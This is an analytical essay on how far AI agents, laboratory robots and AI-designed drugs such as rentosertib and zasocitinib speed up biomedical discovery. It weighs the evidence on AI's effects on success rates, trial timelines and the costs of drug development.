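OpenAI and Ginkgo gave GPT-5 a different task, making proteins more cheaply without living cells. In this method, researchers break cells open, keep the machinery that builds proteins, and add DNA, a source of energy and a mixture of other chemicals. GPT-5 chose the mixtures. Ginkgo's robots combined them in small wells and measured how much protein each made, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next set. People set the goal, prepared the chemicals and supervised the robots.

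After six rounds, the best mixture had cut the cost of a gram of protein by about 40%, from $698 with the best published method to $422. This is a useful saving on a common laboratory procedure, but the comparison doesn't separate GPT-5's contribution from the robots', since almost any sensible strategy might find a better mixture if it could test 36,000 of them. A fairer test would give ordinary optimisation software the same robots and the same number of experiments. OpenAI and Ginkgo also measured the saving on only one protein, and the best mixture for one protein may not be the best for another.

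Testing more options worked here, though it had failed in drug screening, because the robots' test had high predictive validity. A mixture that makes protein cheaply in a small well will probably do so in a larger one, though scaling up can give unexpected results. How well eye cells in a dish swallow beads is a much less direct measure of whether someone will keep their sight. So AI systems should make fast progress on problems where a robot can measure the goal directly, such as enzyme activity, manufacturing yield or antibody stability. This would make research cheaper but wouldn't make it much easier to choose the right drug target.

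### Discovering new mechanisms

The hardest of these tasks is to explain how something in biology works when nobody knows. Co-Scientist's most striking result seems to be of this kind. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA that help spread antibiotic resistance move between species of bacteria. The team found that the DNA takes tails from viruses and uses them to enter new hosts. Before the team published this, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked the right one first, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026).

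This is impressive, but Co-Scientist had some help. Penadés's group had already published evidence in 2023 that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses, so an important part of the answer was in the literature. Penadés also knew by then which question to ask. His team already had the answer, so the test shows that Co-Scientist can reach a correct explanation, but not how often it ranks a wrong one first when nobody can check. Google DeepMind writes that the insight would have saved the team years. It might well have, though some of that decade went into proving the hypothesis, which the team would still have had to do.

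Robin has also proposed mechanisms. In an experiment it suggested, Y-27632 made ABCA1, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats, about three times as active. Ghareeb and colleagues note that this might happen whenever cells clear away more material, whatever the cause. In the *Nature* paper, Robin also proposed using an experimental compound, KL001, to change the cells' daily rhythm and so help them clear material. FutureHouse believes nobody had suggested this before, which makes it the strongest candidate for a new mechanism from either *Nature* paper, though the finding is limited to cells in a dish.

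These systems can find new uses for known drugs, at least as far as cell experiments can show, and can optimise quantities that a robot can measure. There is much less evidence that they can discover new mechanisms. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses in both *Nature* papers as largely straightforward claims that a particular drug would work for a particular disease.

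The models behind these results were already old by the end of 2026. Robin mostly used OpenAI's o4-mini, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ranking, and Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0, according to Nature Asia. Newer models reason much better, so these experiments probably understate what agents can now do with the literature. They provide less evidence about how agents perform when the literature doesn't contain the answer.

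A system reported in the second half of 2026 automates somewhat more of the research process than Robin did. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built it by adding language models and automated reasoning to a robot scientist called Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the system identified questions about brewer's yeast, recommended experiments and evaluated the results with little human help. However, yeast is much easier to experiment on than human tissue.

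OpenScientist, an open-source agent, analyses existing data. In one of five case studies, it built a model from blood proteins that correctly predicted survival in a group whose results it had not seen. This result is more convincing than most because the agent could not have fitted its model to that group's results. It also proposed a mechanism linking tau, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, to a fault in how cells break down waste. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) report in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* that the agent took minutes to finish analyses that would take people months.

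Biomni, from Stanford University and several partners, is another general-purpose agent. It can use 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, and it did about as well as human experts in tests on questions about biological databases and DNA sequences. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used it to analyse months of data from devices worn by 30 people. Biomni reported that people's temperature rose after meals by an average of 2.19°C, and by as much as 15.56°C in one case. A meal can't warm a body by 15°C. The sensor may have slipped off, or the person may have walked into a warmer room. Huang and colleagues nevertheless present the pattern as an insight into metabolism. An expert asked to check the result would probably have spotted the problem quickly.

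Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal", which seems a fair summary of the evidence so far. Most of these systems have a few successes that their developers chose to publish, and hardly any have a known failure rate.

### What laboratory robots can and cannot do

Robots are good at moving small amounts of liquid between containers and measuring the light that comes out of them. Many experiments in chemistry and molecular biology need little else, including those on protein recipes at Ginkgo. A robot can run them all night and record exactly what it did. An AI system can also learn from many rounds if each experiment takes hours rather than weeks.

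Even moving liquid is difficult for a robot, which may crash a needle into a plate, draw up air instead or use the wrong container. Google has built software that keeps an up-to-date digital copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot's arm and the amount of liquid in each well. The software checks each instruction against this copy before the robot acts. In one test, the AI was looking for molecules that bind to the protein myoglobin and found an apparent improvement, but a control experiment showed that the molecule was not really recognising its target. The AI changed its design rules and did better in the next round. According to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a report from China's Science and Technology Daily, Google calls the system a research prototype, and people still review the designs and supervise the robot.

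The false lead is a small example of what can go wrong when a fast automated loop lacks good controls. But automation also makes control experiments easier to run, so a well-designed system could run more of them than a busy graduate student would.

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, who says that robots can run only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that working with animals is much harder. A mouse has to be bred, housed, handled and watched for signs of suffering. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* points out that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and that in some studies the animals have to grow old before they show the disease. Automating the handling of mice would not shorten the time they take to age.

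However, companies can shorten some of the delays around animal work without robots. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that says it can get experimental data on an AI-designed drug in 24 hours. It built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that the real gains come from reorganising the laboratory rather than from AI. But the two probably depend on each other, because a company has little reason to keep vets on standby unless it has a steady supply of designs to test.

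Cost is another limit. Google DeepMind describes automated laboratories as expensive to build, still at an early stage and suited only to some fields. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them, and the UK already has an £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. These sums are large for a university but small for a major drug company, whose main obstacle is more likely to be the limited range of experiments that robots can do.

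### More ideas than laboratories can test

If AI speeds up reading and analysis much more than experiments, scientists should have more ideas than they can test. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group looked for signs of this in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 637 scientists and analysed about 15 million conversations and other interactions with Google's Gemini models.

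The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. About 44% said that over the previous two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data. 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Checking the AI's work used up some of the time saved. Almost nine in ten of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A quarter of seven saved hours is an hour and three quarters, so most people still seem to save much more time than they spend checking. Scientists in health and the life sciences spent the highest share of their saved time on checking, according to an interview with Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, in Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. One possible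 reason is that a biologist may have to run an experiment to check a result, while a mathematician can check a proof on a computer.

The Gemini data show that scientists use language models mostly for general analysis, coding and writing, and turn to specialised models such as AlphaFold for predictions in their own field. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT, and that scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. It's hard to tell from any of these records whether a conversation led to a discovery, because the laboratory work happens elsewhere.

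The survey covered only scientists in the US and the UK, recruited through online panels, which may attract people who use AI more than most. The scientists estimated their own time savings, and people are not very good at this. Fifteen of the study's eighteen authors list Google or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and Google sells AI to scientists, so it has an interest in reporting the seven hours saved. It has less to gain from reporting that users spend much of that time checking its models' work, so the results about bottlenecks are perhaps more credible.

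A growing backlog also doesn't prove that AI has produced a surplus of good ideas. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. Scientists have always had more ideas than time, and without a similar survey from before language models, it's hard to know how unusual 41% is. Most respondents did not report a larger backlog. But the survey is consistent with AI having improved some steps and not others. How much this limits the speed of a whole project depends on how long each step takes, which a later section works out.

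AI may also influence which ideas scientists add to the backlog. Nearly half of those surveyed said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, although most also said it had broadened research agendas and raised ambitions. If the backlog consists mainly of small variations on known results, clearing it would be worth less than its size suggests.

### Deciding which ideas to test

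Google DeepMind calls AI agents "conjecture machines" because they make new ideas easy to produce, while testing those ideas remains slow and expensive. The company expects testing to become more of a bottleneck, since many scientists already struggle to get time in the facilities they need. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) similarly argues that even if AI became better than people at every scientific task that can be done on a computer, scientists would still face limits in choosing what to test, getting access to equipment and confirming the results.

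Google DeepMind wants governments to fund more experimental facilities and open existing ones to outsiders, who could rent bench space or machine time to test AI predictions. It also wants public investment in automated laboratories, perhaps as shared national centres, because few institutions could afford their own, though it admits that automation can't make cells grow faster. The company has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays some independent scientists to test hypotheses that its agents helped to produce. It would clearly benefit from public spending on laboratories that make its agents more useful, and it also asks governments to fund access to the agents themselves, but the advice would make sense coming from anyone.

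A cheaper remedy is to test fewer bad ideas. Co-Scientist already ranks its hypotheses, and Codreanu is optimistic that AI could score ideas for novelty, feasibility and expected value, though Google DeepMind doesn't list this among its proposals to governments. Suppose that one idea in 100 is right and a laboratory can test 50 a year. If it picks at random, it will make one discovery every two years on average, however long its list of ideas. If AI can rank the list so that one in 20 of the ideas it tests is right, the laboratory will average five discoveries in the same two years with the same staff and equipment. That would raise research productivity without speeding up any of the laboratory's work.

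Nobody yet knows whether AI ranks biological ideas that well. Both Robin and Co-Scientist hold tournaments in which a language model compares ideas and picks winners, but the model may pick the idea with the most persuasive explanation. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tests AI-generated hypotheses on a much larger scale. It draws on more than 120,000 preprints and reports ratings from scientists who wrote them, covering the novelty and feasibility of the AI's ideas and their chance of being true. Such ratings are useful, but experts can make the same mistakes as a model, as Peltz's own two picks suggest.

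A reader of Blekhman's essay proposes checking more directly by testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones in each round and comparing how often each group succeeds. This would work, but it would require many tests. If 20% of the top-ranked drugs and 10% of the low-ranked ones worked, researchers would need about 200 of each to detect the difference reliably, which would take 40 rounds at ten drugs a round. Ginkgo's robots could run 400 cell-free reactions very quickly, but the same comparison in mice would be an enormous study. The most expensive experiments will therefore probably be the last where researchers learn whether AI can choose well.

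## AI-designed drugs in human trials

Only human trials can settle whether a drug helps patients, but they are the slowest and most expensive way to test AI's choices. Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), has had the fullest test so far. In this disease, scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. The first patient in a Phase 3 trial received rentosertib on 9 September 2026.

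### How Insilico found its target and molecule

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's software ranked possible targets. The software combined gene activity in patients' lung tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and text from papers, grant applications and trial records. The researchers restricted the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and set the software to look for ones that were new to the disease and that a small molecule could plausibly block. TNIK ranked first.

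Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, and earlier papers had linked it to several processes that drive scarring, but nobody had pursued it as a target in IPF. Insilico's software connected facts scattered across published papers, much as Robin and Co-Scientist did, but the company then needed a new drug rather than an existing one.

Insilico tested the software by training it on data from before a cutoff date and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies would take up later. This is a weak test, because most targets that companies take up lead to drugs that fail in patients.

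A second AI program generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose structure scientists had already measured. Chemists made the most promising ones. The early versions bound tightly, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team redesigned them. The final molecule, rentosertib, blocks TNIK more strongly than it blocks any other kinase tested. At higher concentrations it also blocks several others involved in scarring, so if the drug works, it may be hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from blocking TNIK, the target the AI chose.

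Insilico went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months, for roughly $2.6 million according to Santoro (2026). Insilico Medicine (2026) reports an average of 12 to 18 months across its programmes, with chemists making and testing only 60 to 200 molecules in that time. GSK tested up to 500,000 compounds in each of its antibiotic screens. Insilico puts the usual time to a candidate at two and a half to four years, and Santoro puts it at four to six, so AI probably saved one to four and a half years.

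### What the Phase 2a trial found

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 71 patients in China, which followed safety tests in healthy volunteers. The researchers randomly assigned the patients, in groups of 17 or 18, to one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and 71% of the placebo group and up to 83% of the dose groups had at least one adverse event.

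The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 11 to 186 mL) and fell by 20 mL in patients taking the placebo (−116 to 76 mL). Approved IPF drugs only slow the loss of lung function, so a real increase would be new.

The difference between the groups is about 119 mL, which is above the roughly 80 mL that *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a review, gives as the smallest change that matters to patients. But combining the two groups' uncertainty gives a range from slightly below zero to about 245 mL, so the trial is compatible with either a large benefit or none.

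Dropouts make the result harder to interpret. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest dose finished the course, compared with 88% of those on the placebo, according to *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025). Across the trial, seven patients stopped treatment because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved IPF drug. If the patients who left were losing lung function faster, the average overstates rentosertib's benefit.

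Some evidence suggests that the drug acts on scarring. Insilico's researchers report in *AI Meets IPF* (Springer Nature Communities) that a blood protein involved in making collagen, the main material of scars, fell most at the highest dose. It also tended to fall further in patients whose lungs improved more. However, the blood test covered about 3,000 proteins, so a few would track lung function by chance.

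### What AI did and did not shorten

The dates below come from Insilico's researchers and from Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). The last three dates are planned.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Insilico identifies TNIK as a target | End of 2019 |
| First patient joins the Phase 2a trial | June 2023 |
| Last patient finishes the Phase 2a trial | August 2024 |
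| First patient receives the drug in Phase 3 | September 2026 |
| Last patient joins Phase 3 | November 2028 |
| First Phase 3 results | December 2029 |
| Approval, if all goes well | September 2030 |

The whole path would take nearly eleven years, and AI did most of its work in the first year and a half. Even if AI had produced the candidate instantly, the same schedule would end in spring 2029. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that once a company has a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The gap between the last Phase 2a patient and the first Phase 3 patient was longer than the AI-assisted search for the drug.

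The conventional Phase 3 trial will enrol 320 patients at about 50 hospitals and clinics, and they will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. If half get the drug and lung function varies as much as it did in Phase 2a, the range of uncertainty will be about a third as wide as it was in that trial. That should be enough to confirm or rule out a benefit as large as 119 mL.

### Success rates by phase

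One drug can't show whether AI improves the odds in general. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first estimate of the success rate across AI-discovered drugs in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a Boston Consulting Group analysis. By December 2023, 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1 had succeeded, according to the summary in *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*. Four of the ten that had completed Phase 2 had succeeded.

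The Phase 1 success rate of 88% is well above the summary's historical range of 40 to 65%, but closer to the FDA's rough figure of 70%. The Phase 2 rate of 40% is at the top of the usual range of 30 to 40%.

The IQVIA Institute's 2026 comparison of small companies has the same pattern, with 75% success in Phase 1 but no advantage in Phase 2. It counts only programmes in which IQVIA could verify the use of AI. Roland explains that in most of them, AI designed a molecule for a target that researchers already knew. In a smaller share it helped to find the target, in a handful it did both, and in some it only helped to choose the disease or the patients. The Phase 2 result is therefore mainly a test of how well AI designs molecules. It is weak evidence on whether AI picks better targets, because few of the programmes used it for that.

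The likelihood of approval also depends on Phase 3. Too few AI-derived drugs have finished that phase to give a reliable success rate, so the table uses the FDA's rough figure for all drugs, 25 to 30%. It uses Jayatunga and colleagues' 88% for Phase 1 and varies only the Phase 2 rate.

| Phase 2 success rate | Basis | Likelihood of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Bottom of the 95% confidence interval for 4 successes in 10 | About 3% |
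| 40% | The observed rate | About 10% |
| 74% | Top of the same interval | About 18% |

The FDA's figures give ordinary drugs a 6 or 7% chance of approval. AI-derived drugs could thus be half as likely to win approval or nearly three times as likely, and ten Phase 2 results are too few to tell which. Santoro reports the Boston Consulting Group's own estimate that AI raises the likelihood from 5–10% to 9–18%. That estimate also assumes that AI-derived drugs will do as well in Phase 3 as other drugs have.

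AI-designed drugs have a 40% success rate in Phase 2, compared with an industry average of 29%, according to PitchBook data cited in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The 40% figure is based on only ten completed trials. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 29% chance of success, would produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

A single company will struggle to prove that its AI-designed drugs succeed more often than ordinary ones. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* (2026) calculates that if ordinary drugs succeed in Phase 2 30% of the time, a company would need at least six successes in ten trials, or ten in twenty, to show a statistically significant advantage. If AI raised the true rate only to 40%, researchers would need roughly 170 completed trials for a good chance of confirming the improvement. The field as a whole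 will probably reach that number before any one company does.

### Why Phase 2 matters more

A higher Phase 2 success rate is worth waiting for, because failures cost more there than in Phase 1. Santoro puts the average cost of a trial at about $4 million in Phase 1 and $13 million in Phase 2. If half of all drugs pass Phase 1 and 30% of those pass Phase 2, a company would spend about $70 million on these trials for each drug that passes both. Raising the Phase 1 rate to 88% would cut this to about $59 million. Raising the Phase 2 rate to just 40% instead would cut it to about $53 million, and fewer patients would take drugs that don't work.

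Researchers led by Andreas Bender, including Scannell, reached a similar conclusion in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2026. David Shaywitz, a co-author, explains in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that they modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at each stage. Raising the success rate in trials, especially around Phase 2, helped most. Yet much AI work concentrates on finding molecules, where data are plentiful and results come quickly, which Shaywitz compares to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. The group calls the evidence of clinical benefit so far "disappointingly limited". That is accurate, but few drugs that AI designed in 2022 would have finished Phase 3 by now.

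### Failures and discontinued programmes

Several prominent AI-derived drugs have already failed. Santoro reports that Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, stopped its lead AI-discovered programme in 2025 after early signs of benefit did not hold up. Buntz's list of early high-profile failures includes EXS-21546, a cancer drug that Exscientia discontinued, and BEN-2293, BenevolentAI's treatment for dermatitis. Mergers and shutdowns have also reduced the number of companies that specialise in AI drug discovery.

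About two thirds of drugs developed by ordinary methods also fail in Phase 2, so these failures don't show that AI performs worse, though they are evidence against the idea that AI had already learned to avoid such failures. Santoro argues that a drug can fail because the molecule is poor or because the target was wrong, and that AI has largely solved only the first problem. The strong Phase 1 results and ordinary Phase 2 results fit this explanation well, but a few dozen drugs are too few to establish it.

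### What counts as an AI drug

Whether an AI-designed drug has already succeeded in Phase 3 depends on how "AI-designed" is defined. The best candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In a Phase 3 trial, 36.5% of patients who took it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those who took deucravacitinib, a pill already on the market that acts on the same protein, TYK2 (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). The FDA is reviewing zasocitinib and should decide in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

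The American company Nimbus Therapeutics created zasocitinib with software from Schrödinger, and Takeda later bought the drug for $4 billion. The software calculates how tightly a molecule will bind, relying heavily on the physics of how atoms attract and repel each other. Some people call this AI because a computer evaluated far more designs than chemists could have made. Others reserve the term for systems that learn from data, since chemists have used physical simulations for decades. An earlier drug, deucravacitinib, had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps patients, so a computer did not discover the target.

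A cancer treatment from Moderna and Merck is an even less typical case, because AI makes a decision about each patient rather than designing one drug for everyone. It chooses which features of the patient's tumour to target, and doctors give the resulting personalised treatment together with Keytruda, an existing cancer drug. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI. The companies have announced that the combination met its Phase 3 goals of delaying the cancer's return and spread.

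If a drug counts as AI-designed only when AI both found the target and designed the molecule, rentosertib is the most advanced and none has yet succeeded in Phase 3. A looser definition adds successes, but it should also add failures. Anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should also count every failed drug that chemists designed with similar software, and nobody seems to have done this. IQVIA verifies AI's role in each programme, which is better than relying on companies' descriptions, because companies can change those once they know a result. Santoro notes that AI drug discovery has yet to produce an approved medicine. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, people will disagree about whether it counts as the first.

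### Twice the candidates and the same number of approvals

Formation Bio reports that companies have about twice as many drug candidates in development as a decade ago, but that the FDA's main drug centre still approves around 50 new drugs a year. It concludes that discovery was never the main bottleneck and that the world will soon have far more drugs than it can develop. Formation Bio has an interest in this view, since its strategy is to run trials faster and more cheaply than others, but its numbers are consistent with those Koller cites.

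Part of the mismatch is a delay, because clinical development takes about ten years and today's approvals come from the smaller pipeline of the mid-2010s. However, the IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 launches a year worldwide over the next five years, compared with an average of 78 over the last five. It bases this forecast on the drugs now in late-stage trials and past success rates. The extra candidates have evidently not produced a larger late-stage pipeline, either because they are still in early development or because they have already failed.

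Many of the extra candidates also duplicate each other, which is the "stepping on toes" form of diminishing returns. About a quarter of the roughly 13,600 drug-target pairings in development involve just 37 targets, according to L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026). That averages about 90 pairings per target. Formation Bio reports that a typical attractive target had two or three drugs in development twenty years ago and has seven or eight now. GLP-1, the hormone behind the obesity drugs, and PD-1, a protein that many cancer treatments block, are each the target of more than 100 programmes.

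Liang Chang argues in *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology* that AI could lead even more companies to crowd around the same drug targets. A company with an unproven AI platform is already taking a large technical risk, so it has good reason to avoid a second one by choosing a target that others have validated. AI also makes it cheaper to design a drug for a known target, which lets more companies try. And models learn from published research, most of which covers well-known targets. Chang counts at least 34 approved or trial-stage drugs that act on PCSK9, a protein that raises cholesterol, and more than 300 clinical programmes for CD19, a protein on certain immune cells.

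Chang also thinks success isn't rewarded in biology the way it is in software. A new type of drug usually first works on the best available target, and the next targets are harder. Of about 20,000 human protein-coding genes, perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 make a protein that an ordinary drug could act on, and about 700 already have an approved drug.

Some of Chang's own examples are more favorable to AI than the argument suggests. Researchers have known since the early 1980s that faults in the RAS genes drive many cancers, but chemists took about forty years to find drugs that worked well against the proteins those genes make. One of these drugs, daraxonrasib, recently raised median survival in previously treated metastatic pancreatic cancer from 6.7 to 13.2 months. The obstacle was largely chemistry, where AI is strongest. If AI can shorten the search for drugs against other known but difficult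 targets, patients could benefit greatly even if it never finds a new target.

Additional drugs for a known target can still be useful. Zasocitinib, a later drug for TYK2, cleared the skin of more than two and a half times as many patients as its predecessor. Chang warns of a price war between similar drugs, but patients and insurers would generally welcome one. The benefits shrink as more companies pursue the same target, and the thirtieth PCSK9 drug will probably add much less than the second.

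### Whether better candidates could lead to new targets

The Century of Biology, written by an investor in young biotechnology companies, agrees that the rising cost of trials is the main cause of Eroom's law. He still spends most of his time on discovery, and he expects AI to produce better medicines as well as more of them. Zasocitinib suggests this is realistic. Better molecules would also make Phase 2 trials more informative. When a drug binds its target well, reaches the right tissue and causes few side effects, a failure is fairly good evidence that the target was wrong, and other companies can stop pursuing it.

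Cheap candidates could also push investors away from crowded targets. If many companies can make a good molecule for the same protein, none of them can charge much for it. Formation Bio reports that the prices of drugs that have not completed Phase 2 have fallen over the past ten years. An untested target then becomes more attractive, because a company that proves it works will have fewer competitors, at least for a while. Santoro gives a price of $2.6 million for each of Insilico's candidates. At that price, an investor could try several new targets for what one early programme used to cost.

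L.E.K. Consulting finds that venture capital for early and mid-stage companies tripled over the past decade, while the number of new targets entering tests each year fell by about 70%, a decline that Koller also cites. The decline began before AI could have had much influence on which drugs reached trials, so it is poor evidence that AI causes crowding. But the two trends together do show that plentiful funding alone doesn't lead to new targets.

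Finding good new targets also takes biological data, not just cheaper chemistry. Regeneron had to sequence the genes of about 640,000 people to find that rare variants of one gene, GPR75, protect against obesity. It published the result in 2021, and five years later no drug for that target had reached human trials, despite three programmes to develop one. AI might well shorten the chemistry in such a project, but it could not have found the gene without the sequencing data.

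Formation Bio expects investors to pay little for claims of better prediction until companies have repeatedly succeeded in patients, and rentosertib's Phase 3 results are not due until the end of 2029. An earlier sign would be a rise in the number of new targets entering trials each year, which could come years before any rise in approvals.

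## What sets the length and cost of clinical trials

Insilico has allowed 26 months to recruit the 320 patients for rentosertib's Phase 3 trial, more than twice as long as each patient will be treated. A better molecule designed by AI would not have shortened recruitment unless it allowed a smaller trial.

### Where the time goes

Before a trial can start, a company needs permission from a regulator and from an ethics committee, which checks that the risks to patients are reasonable. It must also sign a contract with each hospital, train the staff and deliver the drug. Goyal, Schibler and colleagues (*Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance*, 2021) timed these steps in nine large heart trials that began between 2004 and 2012. The median site took 255 days from receiving the trial plan to enrolling its first patient. Contracts took a median of 143 days, which partly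 overlapped with the ethics review. The fastest tenth of sites typically finished all the steps in 106 days, so much of the delay is avoidable.

Those trials are old, but the problem persists. In a survey reported by Applied Clinical Trials (2025), 55% of senior site staff said that getting a site ready takes more than five months, and two thirds said that contracts and budgets often cause delays.

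Recruitment is usually the longest part of a clinical trial. The median recruitment time reached more than 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). The IQVIA Institute finds that cancer trials recruited faster than before, but they tend to be slow and made up a larger share of the trials that finished recruiting.

The last steps are shorter. For drugs approved between 2014 and 2018, wrap-up after the last patient's final visit averaged 36 days and regulatory review averaged 11.7 months, according to Tufts University data in CenterWatch's *Trend of Longer Trial Timelines is Likely to Continue*.

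| Part of a trial | Typical time | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | 30 days for the FDA, 2.5 to 5.5 months for ethics and site approval | Legal |
| Site set-up | About 8 months to the first patient, including ethics approval | Organisational |
| Recruitment | More than 16 months | Statistical (how many patients) and organisational (how fast they join) |
| Treatment and follow-up | Weeks to several years | Biological and statistical |
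| Closing and analysing the data | 1 month or more | Organisational |
| Regulatory review, after the final trial | About 12 months | Legal |

These figures come from different sets of trials, and some of the steps overlap, so they don't add up to the length of one trial. A drug also needs several trials, with gaps between them while companies raise money and plan. Those gaps grew by three months in 2025.

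### The whole path to approval

*Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found that drugs the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020 took a median of 8.3 years to go from first human trial to approval. The figure barely changed over the decade. *Accelerating Drug Development* (Smith, Hart and colleagues) found about eight years for drugs approved between 2020 and 2024.

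IQVIA's median of ten years for 2025 is higher than Smith and colleagues' figure, probably mostly because the two use different definitions. Smith and colleagues, who also work at IQVIA, measure the time from each successful drug's first trial to its first approval anywhere. They note that broader measures can include the planning and start-up time between phases. Still, the median in IQVIA's own series rose in 2025, matching its highest level in a decade.

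Companies already save time by starting one phase before the previous one has finished. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a report for the US health department, put the average lengths of the three phases at 28, 34 and 38 months, followed by 16 months of review. Run end to end, these stages would take 9.7 years, but with the usual overlaps they take about 7.2 years. When phases overlap, a company pays for the next trial before it has the full results of the previous one.

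Most drugs that enter clinical trials are still never approved. pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* reports that the likelihood of approval fell from 10.4% in 2014 to 6.7% in recent data. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* breaks down the 6.7% figure, which covers 2014 to 2023, by stage. About 47% of drugs that enter Phase 1 pass it, compared with 28% for Phase 2 and 55% for Phase 3, and regulators eventually approve 92% of the drugs that companies submit.

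### What each stage costs

Sertkaya and Berger estimate that a successful drug costs $172.7 million in direct spending, in 2018 dollars. The non-clinical stage, from the search for a target to the end of animal testing, accounts for only 7% of this. But for each drug that succeeds, companies also pay for the ones that fail. The last two columns below are calculated from the report's success rates.

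| Stage | Direct cost for one drug | Attempts per approved drug | Cost including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-clinical | $11.8 million | 11.8 | $139 million |
| Phase 1 | $7.1 million | 8.0 | $57 million |
| Phase 2 | $21 million | 4.8 | $101 million |
| Phase 3 | $89.3 million | 1.7 | $154 million |
| FDA review | $2.6 million | 1.1 | $3 million |
| Studies after approval | $40.9 million | 1 | $41 million |

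Companies also spend the non-clinical money first and wait longest to get it back. Sertkaya and Berger assume this money could have earned 11% a year elsewhere. Including failures and this lost return raises the total to $879 million and the non-clinical share to 40%. If AI halved the cost of non-clinical work, it would cut direct spending on a successful drug by 3 or 4% but the full cost by about 20%.

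The 40% is much less certain than it looks. Nobody publishes what non-clinical work costs per drug, so Sertkaya and Berger assumed that it equals 44.6% of trial costs once failures are included. They took the ratio from an earlier study that used data from anonymous companies and did not fully explain its calculation. Their success rates also imply that 12.5% of drugs entering Phase 1 win approval, nearly twice the recent figure, so failures probably cost more now.

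The total is also far below Deloitte's $2.67 billion, partly because Deloitte studies only large companies. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that a few extremely expensive drugs pull the average cost well above that of a typical drug (reported in James 2025).

Phase 3 is expensive mainly because it needs many patients. An average Phase 3 trial enrolls 630 patients at about $53,000 each, and a company runs two or three such trials per drug.

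### Why a stronger drug needs fewer patients

Patients get better or worse for many reasons besides the drug. A trial has to be large enough for these differences to average out, and how large depends on the size of the effect. For a trial that compares two equal groups on a measurement such as blood pressure, a standard approximation is

patients per group = 16 × (spread ÷ effect)²

The spread is the standard deviation of the measurement among patients. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

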